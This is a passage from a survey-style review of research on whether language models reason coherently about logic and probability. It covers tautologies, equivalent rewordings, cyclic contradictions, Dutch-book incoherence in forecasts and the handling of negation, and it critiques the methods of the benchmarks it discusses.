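In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) asked nine models for true/false verdicts, but not probabilities, on 103 Lean-checked theorems and 657 rewordings of them. Every theorem was true, so a model that always answered "true" would have had a perfect score.

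Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, collected 365,100 probabilities from 15 models, mostly to test whether forecasts about share prices were coherent. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 16 events, and asked about 14 of them. They left out a contradiction (the return falls in none of the ranges) and a necessary truth (it falls in one of the four). Two more questions per case would have tested certainty directly.

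### What a direct test needs

A direct test has to distinguish a model's confidence in necessary truths from familiarity, a habit of saying "yes", and confidence in anything obvious. The following items would help do this.

| Type of item | Example | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar necessary truth | 2 + 2 = 4 | (Baseline) |
| Unfamiliar sum | 674 + 27 − 60 = 641 | Recall of a common phrase |
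| False near-copy | 674 + 27 − 60 = 639 | A habit of agreeing |
| Matched contingent fact | The city of Paris is in France | Confidence in any well-known truth |
| Unfamiliar tautology | The lamp is on and the door is shut, or the lamp is not on, or the door is not shut | Skill at arithmetic alone |

Researchers already have suitable materials for some of these. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses equal numbers of true and false arithmetical statements, with the false results wrong by 1 to 10, alongside statements about cities. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 1,000 sums and makes half of them false by substituting a random number. Random substitutes are often far from the right answer, so a model could reject many of them from their size without doing the addition. (Both studies use these statements mainly to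 look for internal signals of truth.)

The contingent facts should match the sums in difficulty. One way to match them is to choose facts that the model gets right as often as the sums in a separate trial. If the model then gives both an average probability of 0.97, it treats necessary truths like any other well-known facts.

A near-copy of a tautology can fail to be a tautology without being necessarily false. Changing the last "or" in the lamp example to "and" gives "The lamp is on and the door is shut, or the lamp is not on and the door is not shut". This is true when the lamp is on and the door is shut, so a credence of 0 would be wrong. The experimenter can instead ask whether each statement is true whatever the state of the lamp and the door. The answer is yes for the tautology and no for the near-copy.

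Jev's results show why one readout is not enough. A test of a chat model could record the yes/no probability before the model does any working, then compare it with a number the model states afterwards. Michael and colleagues warn against using token probabilities after the working, because a model that has just written "the answer should be C" is almost bound to continue with C. Stated numbers can be coarse. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the non-reasoning models' answers were multiples of 5%, and no multiple of 5% lies between 95% and complete certainty. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, although a model may not use them meaningfully. Saturation could also make a high number uninformative, which is another reason to include false statements.

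Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice to measure how much its answers varied when nothing had changed. A direct test should do the same, since a difference of 0.02 between sums and facts would mean little if repeating the test could produce a difference just as large.

If a model judges n independent statements without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a credence of 0.99 is too cautious would therefore take about 300 correct judgments in a row, and 0.999 would take about 3,000. Such a test can be cheap, at least for a model like Jev. Li and colleagues paid less than eight cents for 3,360 calls.

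## Tests across equivalent and logically related statements

Researchers have tested many more models on the logical relations between statements than on tautologies. Most of the statements in these tests are contingent, such as claims about apps, birth dates or share prices, but the relations between them are necessary. For example, "every app has chat or video features" and "no app lacks both chat and video features" must be both true or both false, so a model that accepts one and rejects the other has made a logical mistake.

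Such a mistake doesn't show that the model is uncertain about the rule it broke. Someone who is certain that "before" is transitive can still put three medieval kings in an impossible order by guessing about each pair separately. These tests therefore measure whether a model's answers conform to a necessary truth, not its confidence in that truth.

### Rewriting a problem without changing its logic

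Software engineers often have to test a program without knowing the right output. In metamorphic testing, they change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output and check whether it does. For example, a sorting program should return the same list if they shuffle its input.

*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to logic problems. Each problem has premises and a conclusion, and the model has to classify the conclusion as true, false or unknown given the premises. The problems came from three benchmarks that include translations into first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to "and", "or" and "not". A program rewrites the formulas using one of 20 rules, and a language model translates the result back into English. One rule replaces "if A then B" with "not A, or B", so "all social media apps have chat or video features" becomes "every app either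 is not a social media app or has chat or video features".

If a model answers "true" to one of two equivalent statements and "unknown" to the other, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. The error rate is at least half the disagreement rate, so if the answers differ on 30% of pairs, at least 15% of the individual answers are wrong.

Ten of the rules rewrite formulas, two rename things or properties, five rearrange the premises and three change the conclusion. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 3,091 pairs of problems, asking the models to reason step by step. The table shows how often the answers differed under five of the rules.

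| Change | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the premises | 14.8% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 8.5% | DeepSeek Reasoner, 21.0% |
| Repeat a premise | 15.9% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, 12.5% | DeepSeek Reasoner, 20.0% |
| Replace "if A then B" with "not A, or B" | 26.5% | o4-mini, 25.0% | DeepSeek Reasoner, 28.5% |
| Rename the properties ("has property P") | 34.0% | o4-mini, 25.0% | DeepSeek Reasoner, 38.5% |
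| Add "or" and a falsehood to the conclusion | 37.5% | o4-mini, 23.5% | DeepSeek Reasoner, 53.0% |

Across all the rules, the rates ranged from 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, with GPT-5.2 at 26.8%. All six models are now well behind the best available, so newer models may do better.

Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0 where they could but did not measure how often a model changed its answer to an identical problem. Reordering or repeating premises barely changes the problem, so the disagreement rates of about 15% for these rules roughly show how much disagreement any small change produces. Renaming the properties produced about twice as much.

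However, some of the apparent mistakes under renaming may be mistakes in the test. In the example that Zhou and colleagues present as representative, one English premise is that machine learning algorithms trained a certain text summarization model, and the conclusion is that supervised learning did. The formula for that premise means only that anything used to train the model was a machine learning algorithm, which would be true even if nothing had trained it. After the renaming, all five premises have this "for all x" form, but the conclusion is that something with certain properties exists. Zhou and colleagues counted the model's answer of "unknown" as a failure of reasoning, but it was correct because the premises don't guarantee that such a thing exists.

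Their audit could not have caught this because they checked whether the rewritten text matched its formula, not whether the formula matched the original English. They attributed only five of the 360 reported failures they examined to the test itself, but the rate of false reports could be much higher than the 1.4% they give.

In one example from the last row of the table, the new conclusion is that TikTok has chat or video features, or five times five equals one. Adding "or" and a necessary falsehood to a statement doesn't change when it is true. But "five times five equals one" is false because of arithmetic, not because of its logical form. Even if the premises rule out the original conclusion, they contain nothing about arithmetic, so a model that relied strictly on them could change its answer from "false" to "unknown". That change is a mistake only if the set of possibilities is limited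 to what is mathematically possible.

Consistency is also a poor measure of accuracy. A model that answered "unknown" to everything would never contradict itself. When Zhou and colleagues told DeepSeek Reasoner to reason step by step, its accuracy on the original problems rose from 61.8% to 72.4%, but its disagreement rate also rose, from 20.7% to 29.4%. Disagreement rose because the model gave the same wrong answer to both versions of a problem less often, in 13.9% of pairs rather than 29.4%.

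### Separating the wording from chance

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, did measure chance variation. They generated problems from chains of if-then rules and rewrote the rules using three equivalences: the replacement of "if A then B" described above, double negation, and De Morgan's laws, under which "not both A and B" becomes "not A, or not B". When a problem mixed these rewrites, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of problems. Those rates were about 20 percentage points higher than when the models answered the original problems again.

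The wording clearly affects the answers. Liu and colleagues go further and conclude that the models struggle to recognize logical equivalence, not that the rewritten problems are harder. They compared two rewritten sets and found that o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% of problems and from wrong to right on 10.8%. This suggests that the two sets were about equally hard, but it doesn't show why the answers changed. A model that got 80% of each set right, with independent mistakes, would change in each direction on 16% of problems. The models also answered each version separately, so they never had two statements to compare.

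Explaining the equivalences in the prompt made little difference. Accuracy on the mixed problems went from 67.7% to 70.4% for Gemini and from 66.9% to 66.1% for Qwen.

Liu and colleagues then tried to train models to be less sensitive to form, using decision diagrams. A decision diagram shows whether a formula is true by checking one basic statement at a time. The diagram for "if A then B" starts with A. If A is false, the formula is true. If A is true, the diagram moves to B, and the formula is true exactly when B is. The diagram for "not A, or B" is identical. Once the order of the checks is fixed and repeated or unnecessary parts are removed, equivalent formulas about the same basic statements always have the same diagram.

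In their system, LoGIST, a program builds the diagram for a problem and a small network converts it into a vector. Extra layers in the language model use this vector while the model reasons. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,500 problems that contained only if-then rules, then tested it on the rewritten forms. The table gives the results on the mixed problems for two ways of training, with and without the diagrams.

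| Training | Changed answers, without → with diagrams | Accuracy, without → with diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 19.0% → 15.8% | 63.5% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 37.1% → 16.6% | 62.7% → 66.8% |

Under reinforcement learning, the model became much more consistent but only slightly more accurate. One likely reason is that the program that builds the diagrams produces the same one for both versions of a problem, so part of the model's input no longer changes with the wording. The model doesn't have to discover that the versions are equivalent, but it does have to learn to use the diagram. When Liu and colleagues wrote the diagram into the prompt as text and trained on worked solutions, the rate of changed answers rose from 19.0% to 21.3%.

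The method doesn't need perfect formulas. When Llama itself translated the English problems into logic, 73.6% of its translations had the right structure, and accuracy with reinforcement learning was 65.6%, above the 62.7% without diagrams. The time needed to build the diagrams is a more basic limit. A finished diagram shows immediately whether its formula can be true, so unless P = NP, no program can build them quickly for every formula.

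### Contradictions across many answers

Some contradictions appear only across three or more answers. "A came before B", "B came before C" and "C came before A" can't all be true, although any two of them can. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) looked for loops like this by asking 12 models about every pair in a group, such as which of two people came first for all 190 pairs among 20 historical figures.

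Lin and colleagues score inconsistency as the smallest share of pairs whose answers would have to be reversed for all the answers to fit a single order. Finding that minimum is NP-complete, so they used an approximation that may overstate it.

| Model | Recent figures | Ancient figures | Works of art |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 9.5% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| o4-mini | 3.7% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
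| Llama 3 8B | 27.0% | 25.9% | 23.9% |

The three stronger models were much more consistent about people such as Steve Jobs and Michael Jackson than about obscure medieval writers such as Hugh Primas. The logic of "before" is the same in both cases, so the contradictions about the medieval writers probably come from not knowing their dates. A model that made up one date for each writer and kept to it would score 0, even if all the dates were wrong.

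Lin and colleagues came closer to isolating logic by inventing a map with 20 objects and asking for the direction from one object to another. One prompt gave each object's coordinates. Another gave only the distance and direction from each object to the next, such as five units east and two north. Both descriptions determine the same answers, but the second may require up to 19 additions for each axis. Because the right answers were known, the researchers scored the responses by error rate.

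GPT-4o made no errors with the coordinates, but its error rate was about 72% with the chain of steps. DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose from 0% to about 26%. The reasoning model o4-mini made no errors on the east–west axis in either condition, and its error rate on the north–south axis rose only from 0% to about 3%. Both descriptions contain all the information needed, so the differences come from having to combine the steps, as we would expect for reasoners with limited computation.

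### Probabilities for narrower and broader claims

A true/false test can't detect that a model's probabilities are inconsistent with each other if the model still favors the right answers. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported in 2024 that language models' probability judgments were often incoherent, with systematic errors that resembled people's. Later studies have tested whether models follow individual rules of probability, using larger sets of claims.

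Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested whether language models follow the No Drop rule, under which a claim is never more probable than anything it entails. They used 400 uncertain claims, such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Each had a narrower version that added a condition and a broader version that allowed more possibilities. They asked seven models how likely each claim was to be true, using only 100 claims for GPT-4o.

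On average, the models gave the narrower claim a lower probability than the original in only 58.4% of cases, and gave the broader claim a higher one in 71.8%. (A separate test of the same claims and their negations also found frequent violations.)

These figures exaggerate the incoherence because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures. They argue that a rational reasoner should never give the versions the same number, since the versions always differ by something with a probability above zero. That may be true of an ideal reasoner, but the axioms permit ties, and models that mostly write round percentages will produce many of them.

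A more precise measurement supports this explanation. Freedman and Toni averaged the five most likely numbers, weighted by their token probabilities, instead of using the one GPT-4o wrote. This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 66% to 76% for narrower claims and from 74% to 83% for broader ones. Some small differences had disappeared in the written numbers, so a study of this rule should report ties and reversals separately.

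### How saturation can look like coherence

Matta and colleagues tested relations between questions instead of between claims. Many of their questions had two steps. For instance, the question "In which county was the author of *Emma* born?" (an invented example) requires knowing that Jane Austen wrote *Emma* and that she was born in Hampshire. The easier question, "In which county was Jane Austen born?", supplies the first step. They reason that a model should be at least as confident of its answer to the easier question as of its answer to the two-step one, a requirement they call entailment monotonicity.

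One study compared three readouts of confidence for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model: a stated probability, the token-level probability that a proposed answer was true, and the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. With the sampling readout, the model was more confident about the harder question in 31.0% of cases. The reported rate for saturated readouts was 4.9%.

The stated and token-level probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, and two numbers near 1 rarely differ enough to reveal a violation, so the lower rate is not a sign of better reasoning. Extreme probabilities also hide violations of the product rule, under which confidence in the full answer should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step given the first. A model that always states 0.98 is off by only 0.98 − 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.02, even if it cannot identify where Jane Austen was born.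 The average deviation from the product rule was 0.060 for the stated probabilities and 0.257 for the sampling readout.

The saturation is clear when a model rates competing answers to the same question. If it names three different counties in different samples and then states 0.98 for each, the total is 2.94, although at most one can be right. In the experiment, the totals differed from 1 by an average of 5.055 for the stated probabilities and 4.132 for the token-level ones. The sampling readout always passes this test because the shares of a set of samples sum to 1, so it would pass even if the model had no coherent credences.

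Matta and colleagues use a constant forecaster to show that a model's confidence can be calibrated and still not help in deciding which answers to trust. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and reports a confidence of 0.4 every time. Its calibration error is 0, but its right and wrong answers get the same confidence. If it gets 60% of the history questions right and 20% of an equal number of chess questions, its confidence is 0.2 too low in history and 0.2 too high in chess.

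The same forecaster gives every question a confidence of 0.4, so it never violates entailment monotonicity. But it breaks the product rule, which requires 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 where the forecaster gives 0.4, and its confidences in three competing answers add up to 1.2, exceeding 1. Passing one of these tests is therefore not enough to establish coherence.

The sampling readout was much better than the other two at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.825 compared with 0.559 and 0.596. This makes its 31.0% violation rate harder to dismiss, but there are two reasons not to treat that figure as the rate at which the model's credences are incoherent.

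A coherent model can fail the test if it is wrong about the first step. Suppose a model is 90% confident that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Emma* and nearly certain that she was born in Yorkshire. It will then be about 90% confident in answering "Yorkshire" to the full question. If it is only 50% confident about where Jane Austen was born, it will be less confident on the supposedly easier question, even though its credences are consistent. The entailment that Matta and colleagues rely on holds for the correct answers, but they measured the model's confidence in its most frequent answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

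Chance is another reason. If the true shares for two questions are both 0.7, the harder question will come out ahead in about 42% of comparisons based on 16 samples of each. Matta and colleagues argue against a sampling explanation because differences between rewordings of a question grew when they used more samples, but that was a different test. Their results for five other models ranged from 14.3% to 40.0%, with standard errors of roughly seven to nine percentage points, so the differences between models are also uncertain.

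These violations can shrink when calibration improves, although the paper's abstract suggests that they persist. When Matta and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for Llama 3 8B, its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212 and its average deviation from the product rule fell from 0.244 to 0.144. Working through the steps apparently made the model's confidence in the whole answer more consistent with its confidence in the parts.

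### Measuring incoherence by the largest sure profit

Testing one rule at a time can miss conflicts among several rules. Andrews and Sarkar test all the rules together by calculating the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee with bets that total 1, which is the same measure as Dragonevskiy's exploitability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) doesn't limit the total bet, so it considers only whether a Dutch book exists. Without a limit, multiplying all the bets by ten would also multiply the guaranteed profit by ten.

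A linear program can find the best set of bets. It maximizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums, with all the weights fixed. Here the variables are the sizes of the bets. For each possible outcome, a constraint requires the profit to be at least some amount, and the program maximizes that amount. With four ranges for the next day's share return, there are only four outcomes.

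In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in one range, 0.3833 to the next range, and 0.8167 to either. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. The bookmaker's best strategy is to buy a third of a ticket on each separate range and sell a third of a ticket on the combined range. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, so the bookmaker keeps 0.0334 / 3, or about 0.011.

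Andrews and Sarkar applied this to 100 combinations of a share and a date, asking about each event in a separate query. The average profit against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was about 0.2 cents per dollar bet, of which rounding to four decimal places could explain at most 0.005 cents. Against Mistral Small 3.2, the worst of the 15 models, it was almost 20 cents. The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91).

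Incoherence was greater when the questions had more logical connections. For two shares, the probability that one lands in a given range must equal the sum of four joint probabilities, one for each range of the other. Adding events can never lower the largest sure profit, so a rise after adding joint events is weak evidence by itself. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely they were connected. The more closely connected sets had higher profits, by about 0.1 cents per dollar for two shares and 0.2 cents for two days.

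Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. Incoherence increased most when the user added that their gut feeling was "around 70%" or that they felt optimistic, and some details raised it by a factor of about ten. Even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% made the forecasts significantly less coherent. A number like this can make forecasts incoherent if it pulls them all towards 70%, because events that exclude each other can't all be that likely.

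Randomness explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The model gave identical answers on all five runs in 95% of cases, and averaging the runs helped only slightly. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 probabilities in a single query, the incoherence almost disappeared, leaving roughly what rounding would produce. The model could evidently make its forecasts coherent when one query included all the events. In separate queries, which is how most users ask for forecasts, it had to estimate each probability without access to the others.

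## Experiments with negation

Negation is the simplest test of whether a model's answers respect logical form. It takes only two questions, one about a statement and one about its negation, and the model's credences in the two should add up to 1. Conjunction is a less exact test, because credences in A and in B usually allow a range of credences in "A and B".

Early language models often ignored the word "not". BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in missing words, completed both "A teacher is most likely teaching at a ..." and "A teacher is not most likely teaching at a ..." with "school". *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) reports that the large version of RoBERTa gave the same word with and without "not" for 32 of 51 such sentences. In 2023, Thinh Hung Truong and colleagues tested GPT-3 and similar models. They found that larger models were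 sometimes even less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and that only training to follow instructions reduced the problem, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026).

### Repeating the answer that "not" rules out

Recent models still make this mistake. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" from six benchmarks and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They evaluated eight models on about half of the resulting 105,048 question pairs. For only those questions a model had answered correctly in their original form, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated version.

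The models repeated the original answer in 37% (Gemma 3 27B) to 71% (Llama 3.1 8B) of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. When the models changed their answer, they nearly always gave another of the right kind, such as a different city.

A model was more likely to give the same answer to the negated question when it was more confident of its original answer. Logic requires the opposite, because the surer a model is that Madrid is the capital of Spain, the more firmly it should reject Madrid as an answer to the negated question.

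People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the usual question. If the model answers "Madrid" both with and without the "not", this doesn't show that it would give a high probability to "Madrid is not the capital of Spain".

Yoon and colleagues then studied how "not" changes the answer, mainly in Gemma 3 12B. They copied parts of the network's internal activity from its run on one version of a question into its run on the other and measured the effect on the answer. Much of the influence of "not" passed through the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", before reaching the end of the prompt, where the network forms its answer. Very little went there directly.

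At the end of the prompt, "not" shifted the network's internal state in nearly the same direction for every question. Subtracting this shift brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. In later layers, the shift had three effects:

- Attention heads (parts of the network that carry information between tokens) that normally retrieve "Madrid" gave less weight to "Spain".
- Other attention heads gave more weight to "the capital of", which favoured the names of cities in general.
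- Certain neurons promoted particular cities, such as Paris.

According to the psychological accounts that Yoon and colleagues cite, people understand a negated sentence by first retrieving its meaning without the negation and then using that meaning to decide what to exclude. The network instead weakens the original answer and strengthens a default alternative. These defaults tend to be the same whatever the original answer was, so the process is especially likely to fail when the default is the answer that "not" rules out.

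An invented example shows why a model is more likely to repeat an answer despite "not" when it is more confident in that answer. Suppose the model names the city with the highest score, and "not" lowers Madrid's score by 3 and raises Paris's by 2. If Madrid starts at 10 and Paris at 6, they finish at 7 and 8, and the model answers "Paris". If Madrid starts at 14 instead, it finishes at 11, and the model still answers "Madrid". If "not" replaced Madrid's probability p with 1 − p, a higher starting probability would produce a lower final one.

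The measurements partly support this explanation. One attention head reduced its weight on words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Strengthening the changes in both the heads and the neurons corrected only 42% of the failures, so the identified components can't be the whole explanation.

### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. For each question, the method measures how "not" changes the scores of the possible next tokens. It multiplies that change until another token scores higher than the original answer by a margin that increases with the model's original confidence. The model is then trained to match the new scores, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

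In the example where Madrid starts at 14, adding "not" closes only 5 points of the 8-point gap between Madrid and Paris. If the required margin is half the original gap, the method multiplies the change by 2.4, which puts Paris 4 points ahead.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on questions from one benchmark. The table compares its results on the other five with those of three existing training methods. "Variety" is the share of answers that differ from the most frequent answer of the same kind.

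| Training | Changed answers | Changed answers of the right kind | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 97% | 80% |
| ALiT | 85% | 98% | 76% |
| Imitating sample answers | 87% | 99% | 39% |
| Penalizing the original answer | 89% | 58% | 84% |
| Learning from preferred and rejected answers | 99% | 53% | 84% |

The existing methods were slightly better at changing the answer, but the models either relied on a few stock replies or often gave the wrong kind of answer. ALiT slightly reduced variety and lowered the average score on four general tests from 78.0% to 77.7%.

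ALiT helped little in the hardest cases, where the model's top-ranked alternative was the answer it had to reject. In a separate breakdown, the rate of changed answers in these cases rose only from 34.2% to 40.2%. The training seems to have strengthened the suppression without teaching the model to work out what to exclude.

### Probabilities for a statement and its negation

Li and colleagues tested the probabilities themselves, using Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, with Qwen's reasoning turned off. Their 160 items consisted of 100 pairs of sentences and 60 biomedical research questions with supporting passages. Exactly one of three labels applied to each item. For a pair of sentences, the label was "entailment" if the first sentence made the second definitely true, "neutral" if it left the second open, and "contradiction" if it made the second definitely false.

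For each label, the researchers asked "Is it true that the label is entailment?" and, in a separate request, "Is it true that the label is not entailment?" Three labels for each of 160 items gave 480 pairs of questions. The violation is how far the sum of the two probabilities is from 1.

| Measure | Jev | Qwen, yes/no probability | Qwen, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average violation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
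| Pairs with a violation above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Rejected both statements | 1 pair | 196 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Accepted both statements | 31 pairs | 4 pairs | 47 pairs |

Qwen's yes/no probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs. Its stated probabilities had large violations less often than Jev's, but the violations were much larger when they occurred.

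Jev's advantage over Qwen's yes/no probabilities was just as large in a comparison meant to control for saturation, which can look like coherence. On the 253 pairs in which both gave the original statement a similar probability, Jev's average violation was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257.

Random variation didn't explain Jev's remaining incoherence. The differences between its repeated answers would alone have produced an average violation of only about 0.013, but averaging the two answers left the violation at 0.063.

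Double negatives were another possible explanation, because "not contradiction" means roughly "not definitely false". Removing the labels "contradiction" and "negative" lowered Jev's violation to 0.057 but raised Qwen's to 0.385. Qwen had been more coherent on the double negatives than on the other labels.

The word "not" wasn't the main cause of Qwen's trouble either. The researchers also asked whether the label was one of the other two, which means the same as asking whether it is not the first. Since exactly one label applies, the probabilities for the three labels must average 1/3, and those for their negations must average 2/3.

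| Form of the statement | Average that coherence requires | Jev | Qwen, yes/no probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 |
| The label is either Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 |

Qwen gave too little probability to all three forms, especially the one without "not". Jev's probabilities for negated statements were about right on average, and its sums exceeded 1 mainly because it gave plain statements too much probability.

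Jev's violations were also larger when it was less confident, averaging 0.142 for its least confident answers and 0.018 for its most confident ones. Qwen's yes/no violations barely shrank, from 0.296 to 0.272. Qwen could give a label a low probability without giving its negation a high one. For example, it gave "the label is entailment" an average probability of 0.11 but "the label is not entailment" only 0.42.

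Part of Jev's violation for negation may come from sensitivity to wording. Its probabilities for "not X" and the equivalent "either Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as the violation itself. Asking all ten questions about an item in one request did not change Jev's coherence, but GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar put all their share-price questions in one query.

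### Why GPT-5 did so much better

GPT-5 satisfied negation complementarity almost perfectly in a comparison with human judges. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used data from an earlier study in which Americans forecast the 2020 presidential election. For each of 553 participants, the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as a person of the same age, gender, education and state. Each person and each simulated counterpart gave 78 probabilities as numbers from 0 to 100.

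The researchers added the probability that Donald Trump would win a state to the probability that Joe Biden would win it. The sums differed from 1 by an average of 0.248 for people and 0.00004 for GPT-5. GPT-5's average is equivalent to about seven errors of one percentage point in 1,659 pairs.

None of the questions included the word "not". "Biden wins Ohio" isn't strictly the negation of "Trump wins Ohio", since a third candidate could win, but the chance of that was negligible. GPT-5 therefore had to recognize that the two outcomes were rivals, which is a common task in election forecasting and easier than interpreting a negated sentence.

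GPT-5's prompt also included the seven most recent questions and answers. The six questions about single states came first, so GPT-5's answer to the first question of a pair was still in the prompt when it reached the second. It only had to subtract that answer from 100. Qwen and Jev answered the two questions of each pair separately.

Having earlier answers in the prompt may not fully explain GPT-5's consistency. Its probabilities for the four possible results in two states also added up to 1, with an average error of about 0.001, compared with 1.250 for people. Some of those questions may have been too far apart for all the earlier answers to remain in the prompt.

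GPT-5 also reasoned at its default setting before answering, while Qwen answered immediately. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models or reasoning may improve coherence. We could separate these explanations by giving GPT-5 their label questions in separate conversations, once with full reasoning and once with as little as possible.

Knowledge of the election result doesn't seem to have affected complementarity. Imannezhad and colleagues repeated the test with 100 of the simulated participants, using the 2028 election and unnamed candidates, and found no significant difference. GPT-5 still broke other rules of probability. In 18.8% of its judgments about two events both happening, it rated the combination as more likely than at least one of the events, compared with 58.5% for people.

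### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The way a question expresses negation can change a model's answer completely. Hasan and colleagues gave 29 models 14,320 questions about what follows from statements containing words such as "probably" and "must". For example, if Savir must be at a party, is it true that he will probably be there? The researchers turned reasoning off wherever they could, so that the models answered without working through the question first.

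To compare two kinds of negation, the researchers asked the models "Is it incorrect that ...?" and "Is it not correct that ...?", and did the same with "invalid" and "not valid". The prefix "in-" negates the word it attaches to, as "un-" does in "untrue". The models answered 52.3% of questions correctly with the prefix and 33.6% with "not".

A score far below 50% on yes/no questions suggests that the models read the question differently from the researchers. Answering "yes" to "Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?" often means that he might be there. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Under that reading, every wrong answer becomes right, and vice versa. The table shows the rescored results for the five models with the largest gaps, assuming that they answered "yes" or "no" every time, as they did in the main test.

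| Model | Correct with the prefix | Correct with "not" | Correct with "not", if the question invites agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.6% | 26.3% | 73.7% |

Four of the five do better under this reading than with the prefix, so much of the gap probably reflects an ordinary feature of English rather than bad logic. This explanation is incomplete, because "Is it not probable that ...?" can also invite agreement, and the 29 models averaged 56.5% on that form. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by asking whether it was true that the label was not X.

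The models still had some difficulty when the questions were worded more clearly. They correctly answered 71.0% of questions beginning "Is it true that ...?" and 58.4% of those beginning "Is it false that ...?" Many models also strongly favored one answer. The smallest Qwen3 model said "yes" to almost everything, which would lead it to accept both a statement and its negation. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% both on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and on those whose correct answer was "no".

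### Whether the fault lies in how models represent "not"

Asher and Bhar argue that mistakes with negation are unavoidable for any model that generates text from a probability distribution over strings of words. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1. "8,191 is prime" and "8,191 is not prime" are only two of these strings, so their probabilities must add up to less than 1 if any other string has a positive probability. Similarly, every tautology should have a probability of 1, but only one string can.

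The proof is correct about the probabilities of strings, but the probability that a model will write a sentence is not its credence that the sentence is true. With a yes/no readout, the replies to "Is 8,191 prime?" and "Is 8,191 not prime?" come from two separate distributions, so the two credences can add up to 1. GPT-5's election forecasts show that a real model can produce coherent numbers, even though it generates them as text.

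Asher and Bhar trace the problem to networks treating "not" as one more token to combine with the others. They propose that a program instead calculate a negated sentence's probability by subtracting the model's probability for the sentence without "not" from 1. In their example, a model completes "the capital of France is ..." with Paris at 0.80, Toulouse at 0.15 and Marseille at 0.05. The negated sentences then receive 0.20, 0.85 and 0.95.

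The new numbers add up to 2, so they can't be probabilities of competing completions. They make sense as credences in separate propositions, since "the capital of France is not Toulouse" and "the capital of France is not Marseille" are both true. The proposal therefore works partly by replacing the question of which word comes next with the question of whether a statement is true.

The method eliminated the repeated completions in the 51 test sentences, but this was almost guaranteed because the method reverses the model's ranking. In a harder test, Llama 2 7B had to judge whether one sentence followed from another when one or both contained a negation. The method raised its accuracy from 43% to 72%. With correct answers for the sentences without negation, accuracy reached 96%.

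It also had to identify which part of a sentence "not" applied to. In "A man with blue shoes was not sleeping", for example, "not" negates "sleeping" but not "with blue shoes". Subtraction can't correct the original credence, so a model that was unsure of a theorem stays unsure.

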